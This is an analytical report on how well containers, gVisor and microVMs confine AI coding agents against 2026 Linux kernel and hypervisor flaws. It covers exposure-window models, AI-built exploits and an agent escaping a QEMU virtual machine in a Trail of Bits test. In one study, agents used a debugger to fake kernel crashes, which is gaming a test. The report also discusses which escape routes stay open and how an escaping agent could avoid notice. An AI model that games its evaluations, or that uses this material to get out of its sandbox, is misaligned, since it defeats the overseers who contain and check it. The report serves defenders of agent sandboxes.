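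Reports on the AI's role conflict too. Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* credits William Bowling of the security company Zellic, who used the company's AI auditing tool. webhosting.today also names Bowling but gives his employer as V12 Security. OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability* credits Claude Mythos and OpenAI Daybreak. That summary does not name Bowling, and the OECD marks it as AI-generated, so Help Net Security's version is more likely to be right.

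### CVE-2026-53264 and user namespaces

CVE-2026-53264 is a race condition in net/sched, the part of the kernel that decides when to send network packets. *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Lee Jia Jie found it during an internship at the Singapore security company STAR Labs. It was his first work on the Linux kernel. He used AI to identify the flaw, write a program that crashed the kernel, and trigger the race more reliably. Further optimisation cut the time to trigger the race from more than 15 minutes to about five seconds. An agent with a two-hour session would probably have had time for either version, but a quick exploit is less likely to attract attention.

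An AI system called KyleBot independently reported the same flaw two days before TyphoonPwn 2026, the contest for which Lee had prepared his exploit. Lee never demonstrated it there because he had drawn the eighth slot and the category closed after three winners. Mascellino mentions no attacks that used the flaw. Lee reported that the AI had blind spots and made reasoning errors, and he still considers detailed knowledge of a subsystem important.

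The exploit requires user namespaces and two kernel options. Lee tested it on a CentOS desktop; Docker's default filter would probably have blocked it. He also found two flaws in the kernel's performance-monitoring code. Programs could reach them on physical Intel machines running Red Hat-based or Arch systems, because those systems used a permissive setting, but not on Debian-based systems.

According to GajShield, attackers could also use user namespaces to reach OVSwrap, a flaw in Open vSwitch, the kernel's software network switch. Disabling user namespaces everywhere is difficult. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* explains that doing so breaks desktop environments, software packages and container tools. Ubuntu therefore uses AppArmor to allow them for some programs and restrict them for others, although the security company Qualys has found ways around the restriction.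 Sandboxes for coding agents have the same problem, because bubblewrap needs user namespaces when it runs without root. The sandbox has to use them during setup and then block the agent from using them. Without that block, an agent could have reached all five flaws.

### How many flaws remain reachable?

There seems to be no published count of how many recent kernel flaws a program can still reach when a common seccomp filter is applied or user namespaces are unavailable. The number of blocked system calls is a poor substitute, because a single permitted call can give access to many parts of the kernel. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of Linux's more than 300 system calls, but the call that opens a socket, for example, gives access to the kernel code for ordinary internet traffic, the cryptography interface and the RxRPC protocol.

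ExploitGym comes close to measuring the effect of restricting user namespaces, but it applied that restriction together with kernel address randomisation, so its results do not separate the two effects.

Alsawaf's assessment of 481 kernel CVEs helps explain why most flaws are irrelevant to a particular machine. His models dismissed 472 of them. About two dozen of the first 53 were dismissed because they require a particular device or processor, such as an AMD graphics card, a Bluetooth adapter or a Qualcomm chip. A typical cloud server lacks most of that hardware, whether or not it uses a sandbox. Other dismissed flaws affect only debugging builds, already require root, or can only crash the machine.

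Only three of the nine remaining flaws let a local program, such as a confined agent, gain privileges. The other six involve network servers, a malicious file server, special network cards or hostile virtual machines. Of the three, one requires access to the host's virtualization device on certain AMD machines, and another requires a user namespace and a recent networking option, so an agent in a default Docker container normally couldn't reach either.

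The third flaw is in the code for 9p, a protocol for sharing files between a host and its virtual machines. Any ordinary program can reach the flaw where a 9p share is mounted. Alsawaf notes that such mounts are common in WSL, the Windows feature in which Claude Code and Cursor run their Linux sandboxes. Exploiting the flaw would give an attacker control of the Linux system inside WSL, but the virtual machine's boundary would still separate the attacker from Windows.

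These figures probably understate the danger. The models dismissed two memory errors that programs can reach in a default configuration because they rated both unlikely to give full root access. They also checked whether an attacker could combine flaws, and found one plausible pair, in which one flaw leaks kernel memory and the other corrupts it, but could not establish that the attack would work. Claude Mythos Preview's Linux exploits combined two to four flaws, so judging each flaw separately can miss an escape route. The models also dismissed CVE-2026-53362, which OpenAI's agents had just used.

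### How far does the count overstate the danger?

The five named flaws and the three local ones on Alsawaf's list give a rough estimate of how many privilege escalation flaws offer a way out of a container. A default Docker container in early 2026 would have exposed two of the eight, Copy Fail and GhostLock. It may also have exposed Dirty Frag, through RxRPC, and the 9p flaw, depending on the host. Counting all eight would therefore overstate the number of ways out by a factor of about two to four.

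The same proportion of OpenAI's 948 flaws would be roughly 240 to 470, but eight cases are far too few for a reliable figure. The true share for a default container is probably lower, since the five famous flaws attracted attention partly because so many machines were exposed to them. A stricter filter could reduce it further, though a coding agent needs too much of the kernel for a very strict one.

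The count also doesn't reflect updates. Most of these flaws no longer affect a machine once it runs a fixed kernel, and all of them are harmless if nothing in the sandbox attacks the kernel. But an agent that does attack an unpatched machine needs only one working flaw to get out. If only one in 50 of the counted flaws offered a way out, about 19 would remain, and OpenAI had searched only 7% of the kernel's code.

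## How long do machines stay exposed after a flaw is found?

A machine's exposure window for a flaw runs from when someone could exploit the flaw until the machine runs a corrected kernel. The window often lasts for weeks because a fix has to pass through several groups of people. An AI agent can now turn a public fix into an attack in about a day.

### From private report to restarted machine

A typical Linux fix goes through five steps.

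1. Someone reports the flaw privately to the kernel's security team or to the maintainers of the affected code. They may agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes the flaw. Embargoes last 14 days at most, according to a developer quoted in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*.
2. A developer writes a patch, other developers review it, and a maintainer merges it upstream, into the main version of the kernel. Most of this review takes place on public mailing lists.
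3. The stable team copies the patch into the older kernel versions that the project still supports, which is known as backporting. The surrounding code may differ in an older version, so the patch may need changes.
4. Each Linux distribution adds the patch to its own kernel, then builds, tests and publishes a package.
5. The machine's administrator installs the package and restarts the machine. Until the restart, the old kernel keeps running.

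The last step is easy to miss with containers. A team that rebuilds its agents' container images every night may still be running them on a months-old kernel.

*Patch-to-PoC*, citing earlier measurements, reports that security patches often take dozens of days to reach distributions and older versions, and that some take more than half a year because they were overlooked. These figures exclude the wait for a restart, and there seems to be no current figure for how long that wait lasts on Linux servers in general.

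Many fixes now skip the private stage, because the kernel project's rules treat bugs found with AI as public.

### What a public patch gives away

A patch shows which lines of code were wrong. If it adds a check on the length of some data, a reader can infer that the old kernel accepted data that was too long. Carlini and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap to the bug". Attackers can start reading the patch at step 2, while most machines are still waiting for steps 3 to 5. People who wait for a CVE number start later, because the kernel project normally assigns one only after the fix has reached a stable version.

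Developers can make a security patch less conspicuous by not mentioning security in its description, but this also hides its importance from the people who have to backport it. A distribution's engineers cannot study every kernel change, so they look for signs that one matters and may skip a fix described as a tidy-up. The flaw then stays in the distribution's older kernel even though the kernel project has fixed it.

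Even an accurate description of a flaw can understate its severity. The fuzzer syzkaller had found one of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview exploited in Anthropic's tests and classified it as an out-of-bounds read, but the flaw also let an attacker write to kernel memory. An engineer who relied on the label would have given the fix too low a priority.

In software projects of all kinds, a security fix can be on the main branch but not in a released version. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses Nisimi's research into these cases, which he calls backport gaps. They used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find, which helps distributions that look for them as much as it helps attackers.

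### How fast can an agent reproduce a known flaw?

Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, measured how much an agent can learn from a patch. Their system, K-REPRO, takes only the identifier of a fix. It builds the kernel as it was just before the fix and starts it in a virtual machine with the memory-error detector KASAN. An agent then reads the code, writes test programs and examines the running kernel with a debugger. The agent has no internet access and up to ten hours per flaw.

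The researchers used 100 flaws from Google's kernelCTF, so people had already shown that each one was exploitable. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent reproduced 56 of them. The average run, counting failures, took 19 minutes and cost $4, and every successful run finished within 34 minutes. A second round reproduced 52, but not all the same ones. After further attempts at the remaining flaws, the total levelled off at 64.

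The agent had the most trouble with timing and with the lifetime of objects in memory.

| Type of flaw | Reproduced in the first round |
|---|---|
| Races | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Use-after-free or double free, without a race | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Out-of-bounds access, without a race | 13 of 15 (87%) |

A double free happens when code releases the same block of memory twice. One further flaw was of another type, and the agent failed to reproduce it.

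In most failed runs, the agent reached the faulty code but could not create the conditions under which it goes wrong. In 29 of the 44 failed runs, the agent had told the debugger to pause the kernel at a chosen line, and the kernel reached that line in all 29. In four cases across the two model settings tested, an agent used the debugger to tamper with the kernel and fake a crash, which the researchers counted as a failure.

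Memorised exploits explain little of the result. The agent reproduced 59% of the flaws fixed before its training data ended and 52% of those fixed afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Of the 100 patches, 13 had descriptions that did not mention a flaw anyone could trigger, and the agent still reproduced six of those flaws. Eight had descriptions that explained how to trigger the flaw, and the agent reproduced six of those. These groups are small, but they suggest that a vague description does little to stop an attacker with a capable agent.

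The researchers told the agent which changes to examine, whereas a real attacker would have to pick them out. A failed run cost $6 on average, so trying all 14,251 changes in Linux 7.0 alone would cost about $85,000. An attacker could spend much less by first using a cheap model to discard the changes that look harmless.

### From a crash to root

The K-REPRO study counted an attempt as successful if the agent crashed the kernel, even if it did not gain root access. The study also used syzbot's fuzzing configuration, which turns on many features that an ordinary machine may lack.

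Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory errors in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025 and asked it which ones might be exploitable. It chose 40. For each of these, they asked it to write an exploit that gains root access, using other flaws if necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded, so the model produced root exploits for at least 21 of the 100 flaws.

The same model did far worse on ExploitGym's kernel tasks, but there the researchers chose the flaws. In Anthropic's test the model was free to choose them, as an attacker is, so that setup is closer to a real attack.

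Anthropic published two of the exploits in detail. For the more complex one, the whole process took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The model started from a CVE number and the identifier of the fix, and had no human help after the first request. Carlini and colleagues say this work used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. Both published exploits require the capability CAP_NET_ADMIN, which most hardened machines do not give to ordinary programs. Anthropic says it has others of similar complexity that need no special permissions.

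Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, but that protection is only temporary. LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* reported Carlini's view that open-source projects need a plan "on the scale of months" because models that anyone can download are catching up fairly quickly.

### How soon do attacks follow?

Recent cases range from days to months. The US government added Copy Fail to its list of exploited flaws within two days of the flaw's publication. Dirty Frag had been private for only a week when an outsider published an exploit, according to The Record. Administrators had about two months to install the GhostLock fix before an exploit became public.

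A public exploit does not always lead to known attacks. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists public exploit code and an available patch for Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and a flaw called Dirty Decrypt, but it lists only Copy Fail as actively exploited. The tracker may be missing some attacks, since Microsoft had seen a few that may have used Dirty Frag, and it would not include attacks that went unnoticed.

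### The state of OpenAI's 948 flaws

A single OpenAI search in October 2026 found 948 flaws. Shortly afterward, maintainers had fixed 61 of them, patches were in preparation for another 43, and 299 were under public discussion. If these groups do not overlap, the other 545 had no public sign of progress. There seems to be no later public count.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, describes about a third of the flaws as publicly discussed. The word "patched" in the headline is misleading, because a drafted patch protects nobody until the kernel's maintainers have reviewed and merged it. Fikar, in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*, says the maintainers still had to do this.

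The 299 flaws under public discussion may be the most urgent, because anyone could read about them and the kernel did not yet contain a fix. The other 545 were safer, but only until someone else found them.

OpenAI writes in its report that maintainers are moving quickly, and 61 fixes in such a short time is fast by the standards of most software. The kernel project as a whole was fixing 33 CVEs a day in September. At that rate, fixing 948 flaws would take about a month if the developers did nothing else. Distributions would then still have to release the fixes, and machines would have to be restarted.

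By April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found across all kinds of software. Part of the delay came from Anthropic having people check the most serious reports before sending them, so as not to flood the maintainers.

### How many flaws are open at once?

A short calculation shows how the rate of discovery and the length of the window combine. Little's law, a result from the study of queues, states that

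L = λW

Here λ is the rate at which usable flaws become known, W is the mean exposure window, and L is the average number of flaws open on the machine at any time. Over a long period T, about λT flaws become known. Each is open for W on average, so their exposure windows add up to about λTW. Dividing by T gives L = λW.

Suppose ten usable flaws become known each month and the mean window is six weeks. Counting a month as four weeks, L, the average number of flaws open at once, is 10 × 1.5, or 15. If the mean window were one week, L would be 2.5.

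An attacker needs only one open flaw, so the chance that none is open matters more than the average number open, L. If flaws become known at random times, independently of one another, this chance is e^-L.

| Usable flaws per month | Mean window | Average number open | Chance that none is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Six weeks | 15 | About 1 in 3 million |
| 10 | One week | 2.5 | 8% |
| 10 | One day | 0.36 | 70% |
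| 1 | Six weeks | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 | One week | 0.25 | 78% |

In an illustrative case with ten flaws a month, cutting the exposure window from six weeks to one reduces the number of open flaws by five-sixths, but the machine still has at least one 92% of the time. The mean window would have to be about two days for the machine to have no open flaws half the time.

The right value of λ depends on the machine, and it has probably risen. Igor Seletskiy, head of the Linux company CloudLinux, said that one or two widespread root flaws a year used to be typical (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Dirty Frag, Copy Fail, Fragnesia*). At 1.5 a year and a six-week window, L is about 0.17, and 84% of the time no such flaw is open. But in the three weeks from 29 April to 20 May 2026, at least five named root flaws appeared: Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, Fragnesia, Dirty Decrypt and PinTheft. That is about seven a month,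 though several of them need modules that many machines do not load.

A hardened machine faces far fewer usable flaws. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried its exploits in the environment Google uses for kernelCTF, which exposes less of the kernel. Only 21 root exploits worked there, about 2% of the number of flaws exploited on standard distributions (948). If the same share applied to the ten flaws a month in the example, L would fall from 15 to about 0.33 even with a six-week window, and the chance that no flaw is open would rise to 72%. The true share may be higher, since some exploits may have failed for reasons that more work could fix. Even 21 is a lot for that environment, where all the contestants in 2026 had together demonstrated 26.

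### Where the model fails

Flaws do not become known independently of one another. After Copy Fail, people searched the same area of the kernel, and Theori said it had found more flaws there that were still private. Techzine notes that Fragnesia followed just after organisations had dealt with Dirty Frag. Little's law still holds for such clusters because it depends only on long-run averages, but e^-L no longer applies because it assumes independence.

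Suppose the ten flaws a month arrive in two groups of five, and one update fixes each group. With a six-week window, the average number of open flaws is still 15. But only three groups are open on average, so the chance that no flaw is open is e^-3, or 5%, instead of the 1 in 3 million for flaws that arrive separately. The machine spends more time with no open flaws, but also more time with many.

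The law also assumes stable rates. If discoveries keep accelerating or maintainers fall behind, the number of open flaws grows and a long-run average is of little use. The surge in 2026 suggests that the discovery rate, λ, is changing too fast to measure well.

A few very late fixes can account for most of the mean exposure window. If 95% of fixes reach a machine in one week and the other 5% take half a year, the mean is 2.25 weeks, and L, the average number of open flaws, rises from 2.5 to 5.6. An administrator who installs every update promptly can still have more than twice as many open flaws as expected, because the distribution has not yet shipped some of the fixes.

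Flaws that an attacker has found and kept secret are harder to include in the model, because their exposure windows start before anyone else knows of them and no public record shows how many there are. The model best suits an agent that relies on public flaws, as OpenAI's did in July. An agent that can find new flaws itself has more flaws to exploit.

### Shorter embargoes

An embargo is meant to give developers time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw, which works only if attackers do not find it themselves. Kroah-Hartman told iTnews that different groups now report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. If several researchers find a flaw that quickly, an attacker may have found it too.

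Anthropic allows much more time, committing to publish its reports within 135 days of sending them. That suits a small project with few developers, but it seems far too long for a popular kernel that many people are searching with similar models.

Greg Dahlman, the developer who gave the 14-day figure, argues that shortening or dropping embargoes will not solve the main problem: AI has made flaws much easier to find without making them equally easy and fast to patch. He is right that an earlier announcement does not by itself produce an earlier package. It may lengthen the exposure window, since more attackers can start before the distributions are ready. A shorter embargo helps most where people would otherwise delay releasing a finished patch.

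Dahlman also doubts that researchers leak embargoed flaws by discussing them with a language model, because companies take far longer than 14 days to train a new one. This counts against Kroah-Hartman's suspicion that AI services pass discoveries from one user to another, although a service could in principle do so without training a new model.

### Patching without a restart

Live patching replaces faulty functions in a running kernel. It can remove the wait for a restart, which may be long on a server whose agents run jobs for days. Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates and say that fixes that need no restart or downtime may become more important. They also want software distributors to issue more updates outside the regular schedule. Most distributors now do this only when attackers are already using a flaw.

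Live patching does not speed up the earlier steps. If four weeks of a six-week window pass before the distribution has a fix, live patching can at best cut the window to four weeks, which lowers L in the example from 15 to 10. Some fixes, especially those that change how the kernel arranges data in memory, are also hard to apply while it is running, so the administrator still has to restart for them.

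### Do AI-written patches help?

AI can shorten step 2 by drafting the patch along with the report, as it did for all 948 of OpenAI's findings. Review then becomes the slow part. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits take on some of that work. They reproduce each finding, reassess its severity, remove duplicates and prepare patches in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers still decide what to merge. This moves work from volunteers to paid staff, but the work requires people who understand the code.

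The main objection to faster patching is that hasty patches introduce new faults. Górny (2026), a Gentoo developer, writes in *The next circle of security hell* that many people are doing all they can to fix flaws but may still be making things worse. Maintainers have to check whether each submitted fix is valid and whether it breaks something else. Kroah-Hartman advises assuming that half of AI-written patches are wrong. If Hyunwoo Kim is right about Fragnesia, the patch for Dirty Frag led to the next root flaw within days.

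Maintainers can use OpenAI's exploits to test whether a patch stops those particular attacks. They have to judge for themselves whether the patch removes the cause of the flaw and whether every program that relied on the old behaviour still works, because a test cannot confirm either.

The model gives a rough estimate of how often hasty patches would have to introduce new flaws to cancel the benefit of their speed. Suppose a fraction q of patches each introduce one new usable flaw, and that patches for those flaws introduce more at the same rate. The rate of new flaws then rises from λ to λ/(1 − q). If λ is ten flaws a month, the window is one week and q is 10%, the average number open is about 2.8, compared with 15 for perfect patches that take six weeks. The hasty patches would leave more flaws open on average only if more than five in six introduced a new one.

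A bad patch can do harm without creating a security flaw, such as by crashing a server or breaking a network connection. Docker's first attempt to block Copy Fail stopped some 32-bit programs from working. Administrators who have been through a few updates like that tend to wait before installing the next one, which leaves their machines exposed for longer.

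## Do virtual machines confine agents more reliably?

An agent that exploits a kernel flaw inside a virtual machine controls only the guest and needs another flaw to reach the host. Flaws that allow this are rarer, but at least four became public between June and October 2026, and in August an AI agent broke out of an ordinary virtual machine.

### What a virtual machine adds and what it still trusts

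A virtual machine relies on the processor, which runs most of the guest's instructions directly but translates every memory address the guest uses through a second table that the host controls. The guest kernel can change its own memory freely, but it cannot address memory that belongs to the host or other guests. It also has its own page cache, so an agent that alters a cached file, as Copy Fail allowed, changes only its own virtual machine's copy.

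This protection depends on the software that fills in the table. On Linux, that software is KVM, a hypervisor that is part of the host's kernel. When the guest does something the processor cannot complete alone, such as writing to a disk, the processor stops the guest and passes control to KVM. KVM handles some of these requests itself and passes the rest to the virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program on the host that simulates the disk, the network card and other devices. QEMU and Firecracker are monitors that use KVM.

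Network packets then go from the monitor to a networking library or the host kernel's network code, and shared folders often need a helper program. All of this code processes data the guest controls, so a bug in any of it may let the guest reach the host. In July 2026, the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) listed an escape from Kata Containers through its file-sharing helper.

An attacker who takes over the monitor controls a process on the host, though other limits may still apply to it. Firecracker comes with a program called the jailer, which confines the monitor with the same Linux tools that confine a container. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the jailer as a second line of defence and reports a flaw in it that could let someone overwrite files on the host.

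### How much code does each design expose?

QEMU can simulate entire computers, including very old ones, while Firecracker simulates only a few devices. Around 2019, QEMU had about 1.4 million lines of code and Firecracker about 50,000, according to *Agent Runtime Isolation*. Firecracker has since grown to about 85,000 lines.

That last figure comes from Andronchik and Lokhmakov's *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), which also measures how much of the host's kernel different sandboxes use. They ran the same data-analysis script 100 times in each of five products on one server and recorded the system calls that reached the host. They did not test QEMU. The table shows three of the products and the published escape flaws in their underlying software.

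| Sandbox | Different host system calls used | Calls its filter permits | Published escape flaws, May 2024 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona (containers) | 62 | No filter | 4 |
| gVisor | 41 | 84 | 0 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | 13 | 55 | 2 |

Daytona's result is worse than an ordinary Docker container's would be because Daytona runs containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's filter. gVisor uses more host calls than Firecracker because its kernel is an ordinary program that gets memory, files and threads from the host. gVisor's three published flaws in that period either leaked information or had effects only inside the sandbox.

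A low count of published flaws may mean only that few people have looked for them. libkrun, another microVM monitor, had no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave it out of their ranking because they found no public fuzzing or academic study of it.

The system call counts also understate how much host code a Firecracker guest can reach. They leave out KVM, which a guest reaches through the processor without making a host system call. QEMU and Firecracker guests both depend on KVM, but gVisor does not use it in its default mode.

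### Trail of Bits' test of GPT-5.6-Cyber

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes the most direct test so far. The company had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber through Patch the Planet. The tester used a QEMU virtual machine on his own development computer, which had an AMD processor and ran Debian 12, an older Linux release that still receives security updates.

The tester told the agent that it was in a hacking contest and had to break out of the virtual machine and read a file on the host. The agent ran outside the virtual machine, logged in to it remotely and could do anything inside it. It could also download code and research papers. It worked for hours with little guidance, and the tester's main job was to restart the host when its kernel froze. After each success, he updated the software and let the agent try again.

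| Monitor | State of the host's software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU | Debian 12 kernel without recent fixes | Host crashed after about an hour |
| QEMU | Latest Debian 12 kernel | Escape through the networking library |
| QEMU | The same, with QEMU and the library rebuilt from the latest source | Escape through KVM, QEMU and the library |
| Firecracker | Kernel without some upstream fixes | Host crashed, no escape |

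Trail of Bits counts three escapes from QEMU, but in the first, the agent froze the host and did not escape. It used an exploit it had written itself for Januscape, a KVM flaw published a few weeks earlier. The tester was sure that the exploit would have worked after more revision, and the agent's later results make that plausible.

The second attempt succeeded because Debian was slow to backport fixes. The agent used two flaws in libslirp, the library that connected the virtual machine to the network. The tester had not known what libslirp was. Debian 12 still shipped an old version of the library, and one of the two fixes had no CVE number that would have flagged it.

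For the third attempt, he built a version of QEMU with only the features he needed. Over roughly 12 hours, the agent assembled an attack from four flaws: two in KVM, one in QEMU and one in libslirp. Three were zero-days when the agent found them. The fourth had an upstream fix that Debian had not adopted, because nobody had recognised it as a security fix. On a fully up-to-date kernel, the agent would have needed a substitute for that fourth flaw.

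Some defences worked. The agent found a flaw in the host's print server, but AppArmor kept it from reaching the file it needed. It also found an error in QEMU's display code but could not exploit it because the virtual machine had no display.

Firecracker did better because the agent did not escape, although it crashed the host through kernel flaws that upstream developers had already fixed. Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped with more time but does not say how long it tried. A crash is serious on a shared server because it stops every customer's virtual machine. It is a poor result for an agent trying to escape unnoticed, since it ends the agent's session and attracts attention.

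One tester did this work on one computer, without repeated trials, so it gives no success rate. He had turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, which made the host less secure than most. The agent detected this and tried to read host memory through those flaws, but the method was too unreliable, so this setting probably does not explain the escapes.

The agent's position outside the virtual machine may have mattered more. The tester put it there because he expected that its exploit attempts would crash the virtual machine. An agent inside would have lost its session in each crash and would probably have had more trouble learning which software the host ran. Starting outside also made it possible for the agent to cheat, although the tester could check the final exploit for cheating.

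### Januscape and other routes to the host

The Januscape vulnerability (CVE-2026-53359) had been in KVM for 16 years when it became public on 6 July 2026. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, an attacker needs root inside a virtual machine, and the host must offer nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run others inside it. Such an attacker can become root on the host and take over every other virtual machine there. Google paid $250,000 for the discovery (Ars Technica, *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*, 2026).

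The first condition stops few attackers, because cloud customers usually have root in their own virtual machines. Administrators can more easily withhold nested virtualization, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found in May that arrakis, a microVM sandbox for agents, offered it by default and ran its workload as root. On an unpatched host, arrakis would have met both conditions.

The fix for Januscape has to go into the host's kernel, so a cloud customer cannot install it. Five days after the flaw became public, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) listed fixes as pending for all seven affected Ubuntu releases. Until the fixes arrived, administrators could turn off nested virtualization to prevent guests from exploiting the flaw.

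Kim disclosed two similar KVM flaws that summer. *ITScape* (Kim, 2026) is, he believes, the first published research on escaping from KVM on Arm processors. In August he disclosed Zapscape, which again requires nested virtualization and control of the guest's kernel, according to The Hacker News (2026). A host that had kept nested virtualization off after Januscape was therefore already safe from Zapscape.

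PwnEscape, published in October, is more worrying for people who run agents in microVMs. The cloud company Vercel had offered up to $1 million in total to anyone who could break its sandbox, which runs customers' code, including the output of AI agents, in Firecracker microVMs. Yibelo, in *PwnEscape*, reports finding the flaw within three days with the help of an automated research system. Blanco (2026), in *PwnEscape*, notes that the flaw leaked host memory on Vercel's production sandboxes, but that Yibelo gained root on a host only in his own laboratory.

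A flaw found through Vercel's sandbox bounty was in the host kernel's networking code, which processes the guest's packets. Vercel's chief executive had first described it as a KVM zero-day, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). Firecracker's small size could not prevent the flaw, because the packets still reached the large host kernel. Leaking the host's memory can itself do harm, since that memory may hold other customers' passwords and keys. Vercel paid $50,000 for the report, and the flaw has a severity score of 9.3, according to Wallen's *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability*.

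The difference between four such flaws in about five months and OpenAI's 948 partly reflects where people have looked. There seems to be no published search for virtual machine escapes on the scale of OpenAI's search for root exploits.

### A memory error in a memory-safe monitor

Firecracker is written in Rust, a memory-safe language that prevents most out-of-bounds accesses and uses after free, while QEMU is written in C, which lacks these protections. But a monitor must use raw memory addresses to communicate with the hardware, and Rust lets programmers mark such code as "unsafe", which removes some of the language's protection.

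Claude Mythos Preview found a mistake in one of these unsafe operations, in a monitor that companies use in production. The mistake let a hostile guest write outside the permitted memory of the monitor's process on the host. Carlini and colleagues say an attacker could easily use the flaw to cause a crash and might be able to use it as part of a larger attack. The model did not produce a working exploit.

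Carlini and colleagues withheld the monitor's name, but it may be Firecracker. On the same day, 7 April, Amazon Web Services (AWS) published *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), in which it thanks Anthropic for reporting an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker. Neither company says the two flaws are the same. The Firecracker flaw affects only an optional feature that is off by default, and an attacker could run code on the host only under further conditions. AWS says none of its services were affected.

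Monitors need updates as much as kernels do. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found in May that the version of E2B that customers install themselves still used Firecracker 1.14.1 by default, an affected version, though it was at risk only if the optional feature was on. arrakis had not updated its monitor, Cloud Hypervisor, since February 2025. Cloud Hypervisor is also written in Rust, and that May its developers disclosed a use-after-free bug that they said could lead to a full escape in the default configuration.

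### How microVMs fared against the 2026 kernel flaws

Copy Fail affected containers directly. It could affect a microVM only through the guest's own kernel, and in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's analysis it largely did not apply to gVisor, which handles most system calls itself. Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, adds that E2B had never built the flawed module into its guest kernels, so an agent there could not even use the flaw to become root in its own virtual machine. E2B sells microVM sandboxes and published this a day after the flaw became public. Srnka reasons from the design and reports no test, but the reasoning is sound.

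declaw.ai, another seller of Firecracker sandboxes, did run a test. It tried the public Dirty Frag exploit in a Docker container and in a microVM with an unpatched guest kernel. In the container, an ordinary user became root in under two seconds. In the microVM, the exploit also worked, but only on the guest. The testers then tried to see the host's processes, reach its network ports and identify its hardware, and every attempt failed. They had given the microVM's user root from the start, which made the comparison harder on the microVM.

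The container half of the test is less convincing. The testers describe reading the password file and some details of the host's setup, but not taking control of the host. The Dirty Frag flaw they used requires a user namespace, which Docker's default filter blocks. They say their filter permitted the necessary calls, but not whether it was the default.

The microVM result agrees with Red Hat's July test, in which a virtual machine also contained a kernel exploit. In both cases, the exploit was written to gain root on one kernel and did not attack KVM or the monitor, so the results are evidence only that virtual machines contain ready-made kernel exploits. An agent that can write its own exploits could use a kernel flaw to gain root in the guest, then look for a second flaw in KVM or the monitor to reach the host.

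### What is a second layer worth?

Suppose an agent has to defeat two layers to reach the host. Let A be the failure of the first layer and B the failure of the second. The chance that both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If each layer fails with probability 0.2 and the failures are independent, P(B given A) is also 0.2. The chance of an escape is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 1 in 25. But if the second layer fails half the time when the first has failed, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 1 in 10. That is half the risk of having only the first layer, whereas an independent second layer would cut the risk by four-fifths.

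Differences in attackers' skill alone can produce such a correlation. Suppose 40% of attacking agents are skilled, each layer independently fails against a skilled agent half the time, and neither layer ever fails against the rest. Each layer then fails in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of all attacks, as before, and both fail in 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 of them. An agent that gets through the first layer must be skilled, so the second layer has only a 50% chance of stopping it. Against an agent known to be skilled, both layers fail 25% of the time.

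The failures of two layers are more strongly correlated when the layers share code. KVM, seccomp and AppArmor are all parts of the host's kernel, so an attacker who gains control of that kernel through a flaw such as Januscape has defeated the virtual machine and can also get past the jailer around its monitor. The probability of getting past the jailer after defeating the virtual machine this way is close to 1, so the jailer adds almost no protection. It is much more useful against a flaw in the monitor.

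Layers can also fail together because the same people maintain them. In Trail of Bits' test, Debian 12 lacked fixes for KVM, libslirp and the print server at the same time, so an agent that found one missing fix had a good chance of finding others.

Some products lack a layer of isolation that their users may assume is there. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that microsandbox, which uses libkrun, ran its monitor as root on the host without a seccomp filter. An attacker who took over that monitor would face few further barriers on the host. The guest kernel also adds little protection if an agent already has root in its virtual machine, because root can usually load code into that kernel.

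Failures are closer to independent when the layers have little in common. AppArmor, for example, succeeded in the same test. The flaw in the print server did not help the agent get past AppArmor's file rules, which different people had written and a different program enforced.

### Is hardware virtualization enough?

Companies that sell virtual machines argue that they are necessary for isolation. Unikraft calls the microVM "The Only Isolation Primitive That Actually Isolates" in the full title of *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*. E2B and declaw.ai also argue that a container depends on the host's kernel however strict its settings are. These companies profit from this view, but Anthropic also rates a dedicated virtual machine highest. Google's rewards for exploits also suggest that virtual machines are harder to escape. It paid nearly three times as much for Januscape as for GhostLock,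 which allows escapes from containers, though it may value the two for reasons other than difficulty.

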